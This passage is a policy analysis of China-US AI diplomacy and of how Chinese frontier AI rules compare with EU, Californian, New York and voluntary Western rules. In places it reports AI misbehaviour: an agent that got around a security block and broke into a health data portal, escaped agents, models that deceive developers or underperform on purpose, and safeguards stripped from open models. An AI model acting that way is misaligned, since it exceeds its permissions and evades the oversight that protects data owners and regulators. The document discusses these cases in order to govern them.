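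WAICO's defenders reply that older AI governance groups exclude most countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua's CISS, makes this case and presents WAICO as a stronger voice for the Global South. Economic Daily likewise complains that developing countries are seriously under-represented and that governance remains fragmented. They have a point. The G7, which wrote some of the first international principles for advanced AI, has no member in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Officials from countries such as Tanzania and Laos have had few other ways to influence AI rules, so it makes little sense to criticise them for accepting an invitation to Shanghai.

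Creating another organisation is an odd way to reduce fragmentation, especially when the United States and the EU's members have not joined it. WAICO is open to all sovereign states, but in Beijing's view that excludes Taiwan, a major maker of advanced chips. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina points out that Taiwan is building its own language model from local government data, minority languages and traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this effort, even though Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not erode the uniqueness of cultures.

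Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been very successful, but considers this offer more attractive than most because developing countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules that others wrote. Schaefer would take WAICO seriously once a broader range of countries joined. Broader membership would help with frontier AI risk only if it brought in other countries with leading laboratories, or if existing members used their membership to ask China how it tests its own models.

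## Talks between China and the United States

The United States has not joined WAICO, so it and China, whose companies build most frontier models, have to discuss the risks directly. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and that each side should have a way to alert the other to serious AI incidents. No agreement they have published limits what Chinese companies may train or release.

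### Geneva, Lima and a two-year pause

Xi and President Biden agreed to government talks on AI after their San Francisco summit in 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that they discussed the technology's risks and global governance. MacCarthy and Schonander write in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), that the meeting dealt with military applications and went badly because the delegations did not match. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

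Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, gives a harsher account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that the Americans set out the gravest shared risks and the Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Both accounts are American, and neither quotes a Chinese participant. Beijing treats access to chips as part of AI governance, so its diplomats were not necessarily avoiding other subjects by raising chip controls. But without engineers, they could hardly have discussed how to test a model.

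Six months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this involved little bargaining, because each government already thought the restraint wise and officials negotiated only when and where to announce it. McGuire calls the agreement important but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up AI's advantages in any other military field.

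China therefore accepted a restraint that it probably wanted anyway, without inspections or definitions. The definitions would matter in a crisis. Suppose a commander receives a warning from an AI system, based on radar data, that missiles will land in eight minutes. A person still decides how to respond, but the software has largely determined the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines and detailed procedures, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun would also bring in Britain, France and Russia.

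The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. In early 2026 Chinese experts pressed for a return to official talks, including Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who spoke at Davos. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic shared it with selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, so that they could fix their systems. None of these organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Both governments now had reason to worry, Washington because others might build or steal such a model and Beijing because it could not examine Mythos.

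### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry reported a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, but did not name any topics. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the purpose narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

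Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. In September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in New York, the two sides held what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. CCTV's report on the same Commerce Ministry briefing adds that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue. The ministry gave some detail on the trade topics, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, but did not say what the two men discussed about AI.

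Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards both governments published almost the same few sentences on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side, taking the American wording from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
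|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
| Its purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to set up a bilateral channel | Agreed to set up a bilateral channel |

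Such close wording suggests that officials negotiated the text line by line. The wording differs only in the name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. The Chinese government went on calling it AI. The difference is harmless while officials only exchange views, but it could make a rule ambiguous, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and nobody has announced such a system.

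Neither text mentions human control, weapons, cyberattacks or testing. Chinese caution does not fully explain these omissions. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi used the White House meeting to urge safeguards and human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing would have conceded nothing by accepting a sentence on human control, since Xi had used the phrase since 2023, so its absence reflects Washington's position more than Beijing's.

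The leaders also arranged for their armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes China's one-page statement as "light on details" and says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship's stability depend less on the two leaders.

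### What happened in Shenzhen

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI in or by November. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release there, and ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most specific public agenda either government had given since the talks resumed.

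Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI, reporting that Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The longer Chinese-language readout adds that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm goods and energy. The same day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

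Neither Chinese readout announces a round of the AI dialogue, its results or a date for the next one. Five days later, Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as scheduled for November. Officials may have held it quietly or counted the leaders' conversation as the round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had summarised Bessent's plans as a new "Shenzhen dialogue", which would fit the second explanation. In either case, the public has no agreed text from November to compare with September's.

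On 20 November, however, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If Beijing accepts this description, the new agreement goes well beyond the Lima one, and McGuire was wrong to think nuclear weapons were a special case.

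But neither Chinese readout mentions military AI. Chinese state television still repeats the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, so Beijing does not hide commitments of this kind. Bessent may have taken Xi's general statement about human control as a military promise, or the leaders may have reached an understanding that Beijing left out of its readouts to avoid being held to it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted at the end of the month that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

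BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. This report deserves less weight because the Chinese readouts do not confirm it and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech that day. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel needs

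The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks. Commentators compare it to the "red telephone", the encrypted telegraph line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders on both sides knew roughly what they would use that line for, but AI incidents are more varied, and many would not look like AI incidents at first.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was gathering Australian medical data when a security block stopped it. According to CCTV, it got around the block, broke into a data portal at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised in September. If the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, Chinese engineers would have seen an intruder arriving from American servers and would probably have suspected espionage first. A quick message from Washington could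 have corrected that suspicion, provided four things were already in place.

| What the channel needs | Why | What was public by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | Both sides must know whether an escaped agent, a stolen model or a flood of fake news counts | Only the phrase "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
| An alert threshold | Too low, and staff ignore the messages; too high, and the warning comes too late | Bessent says "serious" incidents; no criteria |
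| Staffed contacts | Someone must read the message at 3 a.m. and know which engineers to wake | No office or official named |
| A duty to respond | The sender must know whether silence means anger, confusion or a lunch break | None announced |

Berkowitz pointed out the first two gaps in September. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the other two still open on 17 November. Governments have good reasons to keep telephone numbers secret, and some of what seems to be missing may exist in private. But companies also need to know the definition and the threshold, because a laboratory cannot report an incident to its government in time if it doesn't know that the government wants to hear about it.

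It is not clear whether the channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that, as far as he knew, it was already running, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Officials may have exchanged contact details and still be writing the procedures.

The two governments could disagree over the definition. TC260's emergency guidelines put some large-scale AI misinformation in their most serious category. American officials would probably not treat a political rumour about the Chinese leadership as an emergency, and if Beijing reported one, they might suspect it wanted help with censorship. They might, however, want to hear about any Chinese open-weight model that criminals had used in an attack, and Beijing could regard that as a disguised commercial complaint. It would be sensible to begin with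 cases that neither side can see as political, such as an agent that has escaped its operator and is active on the other country's networks.

CCTV also describes an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time. If American forces boarded a Chinese ship after such an error, it would be both an AI incident and a naval one, so the two governments need to decide whether officials should use the AI channel or the military one.

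Neither government can warn the other about something it has not heard of. Unless the promised AI law requires disclosure, a Chinese laboratory could keep quiet about an escaped model, and Beijing would not know to use even the best-designed hotline.

### Who speaks for China

China's negotiators have changed since Geneva. In 2024 the delegation came from the foreign policy side of the government, where the Foreign Ministry's arms control department coordinates work on AI. In September 2026 He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of trade talks with Washington, led the discussion. The Commerce Ministry announced the discussion and promised to stay in touch with the United States through the trade mechanism.

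He outranks the diplomats and can settle things that they cannot. But his team handles tariffs and market access, and the Commerce Ministry also drafted the October export controls on AI technology. With AI in the trade talks, Chinese negotiators could more easily offer cooperation on AI incidents in return for chips, or threaten to withdraw it when Washington tightens its export controls. McGuire wants the dialogue to deal only with safety, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, who disagree with him about much else. The United States has created the same problem by giving the work to the Treasury.

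The people who would understand an alert work outside the Commerce Ministry. CAC inspects chatbots, MIIT's think tank CAICT tests models, and Shanghai AI Lab has the most advanced tests for deception and self-replication. If the ministry received an American message about a runaway agent, officials would have to forward it to those bodies and to the security services, perhaps within minutes. Neither government has named the technical staff who took part in the New York session, if there were any.

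In July, MacCarthy and Schonander repeated a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and worried that he would make the first session political. They also cited the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks a senior figure helps only if both sides also bring cyber, AI, intelligence and laboratory experts. Cai attended the Shenzhen meeting with Wang Yi and He Lifeng, but a chief of staff would normally attend, so his presence does not show that he has taken over the subject.

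### The distillation dispute

Two weeks before the Washington summit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. This gives the developer some of the strong model's abilities for much less than that model cost to build. Developers everywhere distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors.

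Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). This is true, but Washington objects to companies copying a rival's model against its terms, and being allowed to copy their own models does not justify that. A better reply would address the evidence, for instance by explaining what the accused companies used the accounts for or denying that they had them.

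The two sides also differ on how much distillation matters. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Chinese progress depends mostly on the outputs of American models, American companies could slow it by blocking accounts, and Washington would have less need of Beijing's agreement in the safety talks. But blocking accounts would leave most of the risk in place if Chinese laboratories can advance on their own.

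McGuire describes distillation and chip smuggling as parts of a campaign to steal American technology, and views China's interest in dialogue the same way. The dispute over distillation does make some exchanges harder. An American laboratory explaining how it tests a model's hacking skill might have to show examples of good answers, which are what a distiller collects. The two sides could avoid this by discussing test design, testing conditions and scoring methods while each keeps its own questions and results private.

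### Would Beijing keep a commitment?

McGuire accepts that both countries want to stop terrorists from building biological weapons with AI, but he doubts that Beijing would make concessions to prevent it. He argues that Chinese leaders fear falling further behind the United States more than they fear dangerous models in the wrong hands, and that they see dialogue as a way to get technology. He adds that China has refused serious arms control, has a poor record of keeping its commitments, and never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into cooperating. He also thinks any agreement on AI would be impossible to verify.

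His remedy is to put pressure on China through tighter chip controls. In the spring of 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and that tighter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. In his view, Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on America's, and it would keep the agreement because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating.

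The evidence from Geneva supports part of McGuire's argument, since Beijing cared about chips and did not send people who could discuss technical risks. But he gives no example of Chinese diplomats obtaining technology, or even useful information, from the 2024 meeting. His argument is also much stronger for some commitments than for others. A government anxious to catch up would resist a cap on training because it would slow it down. It has much less reason to resist reporting an escaped AI agent, which would be somewhat embarrassing but would not use any computing power.

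The remedy also fits awkwardly with McGuire's report that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. China would have more reason to believe this, and to treat any limit as a trap, if it were two years behind rather than eight months. Pressure might still work if Beijing came to fear American AI enough, but it might also persuade Chinese leaders that catching up was a matter of survival.

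MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings between technical staff from both governments instead of a negotiation. The staff would compare how they assess and reduce a few risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each country would adopt the measures it found useful without needing the other to promise the same. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan and offer the Lima agreement as a model. The arrangement needs little trust because neither country makes a promise it could break. But it cannot produce restraint that either side finds burdensome, and a ban on releasing a dangerous model would be costly for the company that built it.

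In July they thought that Triolo's idea of a crisis management mechanism with agreed red lines was more than the next phase could deliver. This was too cautious, since ten weeks later the leaders agreed to a channel for incidents, though without any published red lines.

Chinese scholars who favour talks are fairly open about the limits of what talks can achieve. AI Safety in China collected several of their views around the time of the Beijing summit. Xiao Qian of CISS called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested narrower steps, such as scenario exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said the two sides could share incident reporting, evaluation methods and attempts to break models' safeguards. But she said China would not agree to join review or compliance systems that Washington had designed alone, and warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models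 or cloud services. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead a response.

These are not official positions, though official language has moved in the same direction. Xi mentioned loss of control in July and raised human control with Trump in both Washington and Shenzhen. That makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders ignore the subject. But it is little evidence of whether they would make sacrifices to address it, because a leader who only wanted to look responsible could say the same things.

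#### Conduct that would tell

China is about as likely to attend meetings, praise cooperation and sign general statements if McGuire is right as if his critics are. These actions are therefore weak evidence for either view, and other conduct would be more informative.

The makeup of China's delegation and what it asks for are one indication of whether McGuire is right. A delegation with engineers from CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab who ask how Americans detect a model that underperforms on purpose would be evidence against his view, while trade officials asking for chips and access to Mythos would support it. The published record of the New York session shows only who led it.

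On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi still called for coordination on AI safety, which suggests that he does not make coordination conditional on access to chips. This is weak evidence, because Xi also wanted to protect a trade truce and so had reason to stay polite. Keeping the incident channel open through a serious quarrel over Taiwan or sanctions would be much stronger evidence.

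China's domestic rules are a more reliable test of Beijing's priorities than its statements abroad, because the rules would burden Chinese companies whatever the Americans did. McGuire's account of those priorities would look wrong if Beijing required laboratories to report escapes and deception by their models, and delayed an open-weight release that failed a test. His account would hold up better if Beijing kept calling for international coordination while automatically licensing every release.

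The same tests apply to Washington. The American government opposes global rules, hesitates over guardrails, and has not publicly asked Beijing for a commitment that would require a significant sacrifice. Nobody therefore knows how Beijing would respond, and McGuire's prediction has not been properly tested.

The strongest evidence of Beijing's intentions would be an alert about a Chinese model, sent before the Americans had discovered the problem themselves. A government interested only in gaining technology would have no reason to send one, since it would embarrass a Chinese company and reveal something about what its model could do. Outsiders might never hear of such an alert, but the two governments could at least publish how many each had sent in a year, without giving the details.

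## How Chinese and Western frameworks differ

China's approach to AI has no single Western counterpart. The EU and a few American states have passed laws on the most powerful models, while the US federal government relies on voluntary promises and opposes global rules. A fair comparison treats laws, company promises and diplomatic texts separately.

### The Western comparators

The EU's AI Act imposes the most extensive duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, warns that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years and suggests that the European Commission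 also consider what models can do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

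The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a two-page promise by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

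Frontier safety frameworks are developers' own published rules for dangerous capabilities. The 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to write them, and the UK government expected the companies to take advice from governments on where to set their thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a framework. None is Chinese, though the list includes other non-Western companies such as Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

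Google DeepMind (2025) sets "critical capability levels" to mark the threats that need the strictest measures, on the same principle as Shanghai AI Lab's red lines. It added a set of "tracked" levels in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a newsletter review, approved of the addition but found that the company still relied on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. Chinese companies that set their own "risk baselines" have the same weakness.

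The new laws are starting to shape these documents. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit both the Californian act and the EU's Code. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, also draws on both the act and the Code, and METR marks the passages that derive from each.

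### Which summit declarations China signed

China has signed the broadest declaration at three of the four AI summits since 2023, but it has not signed the texts about testing models.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | Not listed | Listed |
| Seoul statement on AI safety science, May 2024 | Not listed | Listed |
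| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Attended, not listed | Listed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session at Bletchley. According to Concordia AI, he called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a stronger voice, and offered to increase China's dialogue on AI safety "with all sides". Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said afterwards that it was "a good start" that China had signed the same text as everyone else.

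The next day a smaller group agreed on the need to test models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, none of them Chinese. The same ten countries and the EU appear in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The ten countries are the United States and its allies and close partners, so China's absence may be due as much to who was invited as to Chinese policy.

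The ministers' meeting in Seoul is a better test because China attended. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names 27 countries and the EU, including countries outside the circle of American allies such as India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. They agreed to work together on thresholds for "severe risk", including the risk of models that evade human oversight. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended but did not join. None of the texts discussed here contains a public explanation from China. It may have objected to the thresholds, to joining that group of countries, or to wording on another subject.

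China and the United States reversed positions in Paris. China is on the list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), but the United States and Britain did not sign, according to Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The Paris text was mostly about access, jobs, energy and development. It included praise for the earlier summits' work on safety but added almost nothing to it, so signing it committed China to little.

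The New Delhi declaration committed governments to even less. In the version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and take note of several voluntary platforms. The text contains nothing about catastrophic harm or human control. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that both the American and Chinese governments had endorsed it. Both could do so because the declaration left out nearly all the issues they might have disputed.

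### Bletchley beside Shanghai

Comparing the Bletchley and Shanghai declarations shows what China will accept in a shared text and what it chooses to write itself.

The Bletchley and Shanghai texts are far apart on catastrophic risk. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does something other than what people want. The Shanghai text promises stronger cybersecurity and action against hacking, but it does not mention catastrophic harm or dangers from biotechnology, and it refers to control only in general terms such as "controllability".

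The Bletchley Declaration also placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on frontier developers and encouraged them to disclose how they planned to measure harmful capabilities. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office version of the later declaration says industry should write "self-discipline norms" and places no special duty on the companies that build the strongest models.

The two texts differ on development mainly in emphasis. The Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's benefits, calls for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and welcomes policies to help developing countries build capacity. But it gives that help only half a paragraph, whereas the Shanghai text begins with development and spends more space on it than on anything else. The Shanghai text also calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" for all countries, which Bletchley does not mention.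 An American official would find it harder to sign a sentence about equal rights to develop AI than one about capacity building, because equal rights could conflict with US chip controls.

The Bletchley Declaration favoured cooperation through existing forums, further summits and a scientific network, with each government writing its own "risk-based policies". China wanted decisions to go mainly through the UN, with more say for poorer countries. Both texts leave the rules to national governments, and neither gives a country a way to challenge how another handles a dangerous model.

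### The rules side by side

The table separates binding rules from guidance where a cell contains both. Its last column combines the voluntary promises in the Accord with those in companies' own frameworks.

| | China | European Union | California and New York | Accord and company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks named | Rules: banned content, discrimination, harm to users. Guidance: also weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Mass harm from weapons, autonomous attacks or loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking |
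| Trigger for extra duties | Offering a service to the public | Presumed above 10^25 operations | California: above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Training or deploying a frontier model; capability thresholds |
| Testing before release | Compulsory for public services, mainly on content | Compulsory evaluation for systemic risks | Developer publishes its method and a summary of results | Developer monitors and tests its own models |
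| Incident reporting | Rules: illegal content. Guidance: wider AI incidents | Compulsory for serious incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Accord: problems go to a board committee |
| Independent audit | No general duty for frontier models; officials test chatbots themselves | Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Accord: outside auditor |
| Enforcement | CAC can stop a launch or order changes | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market | Fines of up to $1 million, higher for repeat violations in New York | None in law |
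| Open weights | Encouraged; guidance on misuse | No exemption from systemic-risk duties | No exemption | Varies by company |
| Content control | Extensive, including political speech | No official approval of political answers | None in these acts | Not one of the Accord's four layers |
| Role of developing countries | Central to diplomacy: training, technology, WAICO | None in these duties | None | None in the Accord; Bletchley supports capacity building |

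Illinois has gone further than California and New York on audits. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm MoFo.

The row on open weights leaves out some change in China's approach. According to 华侨网, the presenter in the Chinese television interview about TC260's framework said that version 3.0 sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. These prohibitions are worth stating, but guidance will do little to deter a criminal who has already downloaded a model.

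The row on developing countries partly compares unlike things. The Western entries come from domestic laws, which have no reason to address developing countries, and China's domestic rules don't address them either. The real difference is in diplomacy, where China has made aid for poorer countries the main part of its offer, while the Western summits treated it as one item among several, at least until the Paris summit.

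### One model, three sets of duties

A hypothetical Chinese company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In the company's tests, the model finds serious, previously unknown flaws in software that hospitals use. The company plans to offer the model in China, the EU and California.

#### During training

In China, the rules on generative AI services do not yet apply, because the public has no access. The company's ethics committee may have to review the project, but there is no official threshold for rejecting it.

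The model passes the EU's threshold when training is 5 percent complete. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The model passes California's threshold halfway through training. The company must then have a published framework and regularly send state officials a summary of any catastrophic risk from using the model internally, a risk that the other laws mostly address later.

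#### Before release

China is the only one of the three that requires government approval before launch. The company runs thousands of test questions on its model and submits the results to CAC. A model that refuses every hacking request and gives acceptable answers on Chinese history will probably pass, without anyone having measured how well it finds security flaws once a user gets around the refusals.

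In Europe, the company must measure this. If it follows the Code of Practice, it compares the result with risk tiers for cyber offence, adds safeguards, looks for qualified outside evaluators and sends the Commission a report on the model. The company does not need the Commission's approval to release the model, but the Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

California requires a company to publish a report by the day it releases a model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A company could therefore argue that helping human hackers find flaws falls outside the definition,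 even though people are most likely to misuse this model in that way.

The US federal government has a voluntary scheme that fits the case better. An executive order of June 2026 lets a developer give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). A Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer. Outsiders also had trouble judging the scheme because the government had not published it by 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to do so.

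#### If the company publishes the weights

Under China's October draft, the company would need an export licence because the model exceeds 10^26 operations, but officials would normally grant it automatically. The EU's duties would still apply in full, so the company would have to explain how its safeguards could work on copies it does not control. That would be difficult because safeguards can be stripped from open models. Concordia AI reported that in 2023, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and two universities did this to several models with 100 harmful examples and one hour on a single graphics chip. California has no special rule for open release, but the company would still have to publish its report.

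#### After an accident

Suppose an AI agent running on the model breaks into a hospital network and copies patients' records, but nobody is hurt. In China, under TC260's guidelines, the company should report a significant incident, and the general cybersecurity rules may require the hospital to do so. In Europe, the company must report any serious incident without undue delay, and the Code's shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of records that left the hospital running might have a longer deadline, or none if the harm were small enough.

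In California, the company might have nothing to report. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts if it reaches the catastrophic level. But the act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, so whether the company must report could depend on how the agent escaped.

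The company would therefore face its first real obstacle in China, its hardest questions in Europe and its most public disclosure in California. It could fully satisfy the Chinese authorities without producing the main evidence European officials want, and even after doing all the European work, it would still have to start from scratch on political content in China.

### "China ignores catastrophic risk"

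This claim was wrong by November 2023, when China signed the Bletchley warning, and the frameworks, speeches and laboratory tests since then have weakened it further. It is more accurate to say that China imposes few binding duties aimed at catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer also judged in October 2025 that Chinese testing for frontier risks lagged behind American testing. But the US federal government imposes few binding duties of this kind either, so anyone who treats the lack of a binding national test as proof of China's indifference has to conclude the same about Washington.

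Chinese and Western outlooks do seem to differ. A September 2026 article by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, contrasts an American debate about whether frontier AI could threaten humanity with the view of Chinese policymakers, who largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Officials who hold this view need not be complacent, since governments also regard nuclear power stations as governable and inspect them constantly. But the view could mislead them if they trusted familiar inspection methods on a model that can detect when it is being inspected.

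### "China puts development first and the West puts safety first"

The first half of this claim is mostly right. In one sentence of the Chinese text of its latest framework, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点), so the sentence can be quoted in support of either aim. Sheehan and Singer find that, in practice, Beijing gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks.

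Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar interviewed about the framework, rejects the idea that safety and innovation conflict. Wen argues that safety measures should be proportionate to the risk, and that an unsafe innovation may do so much damage that it barely counts as innovation, according to 华侨网. This is sensible for most products, but less helpful for a laboratory deciding whether to spend three months testing a model while a competitor releases one.

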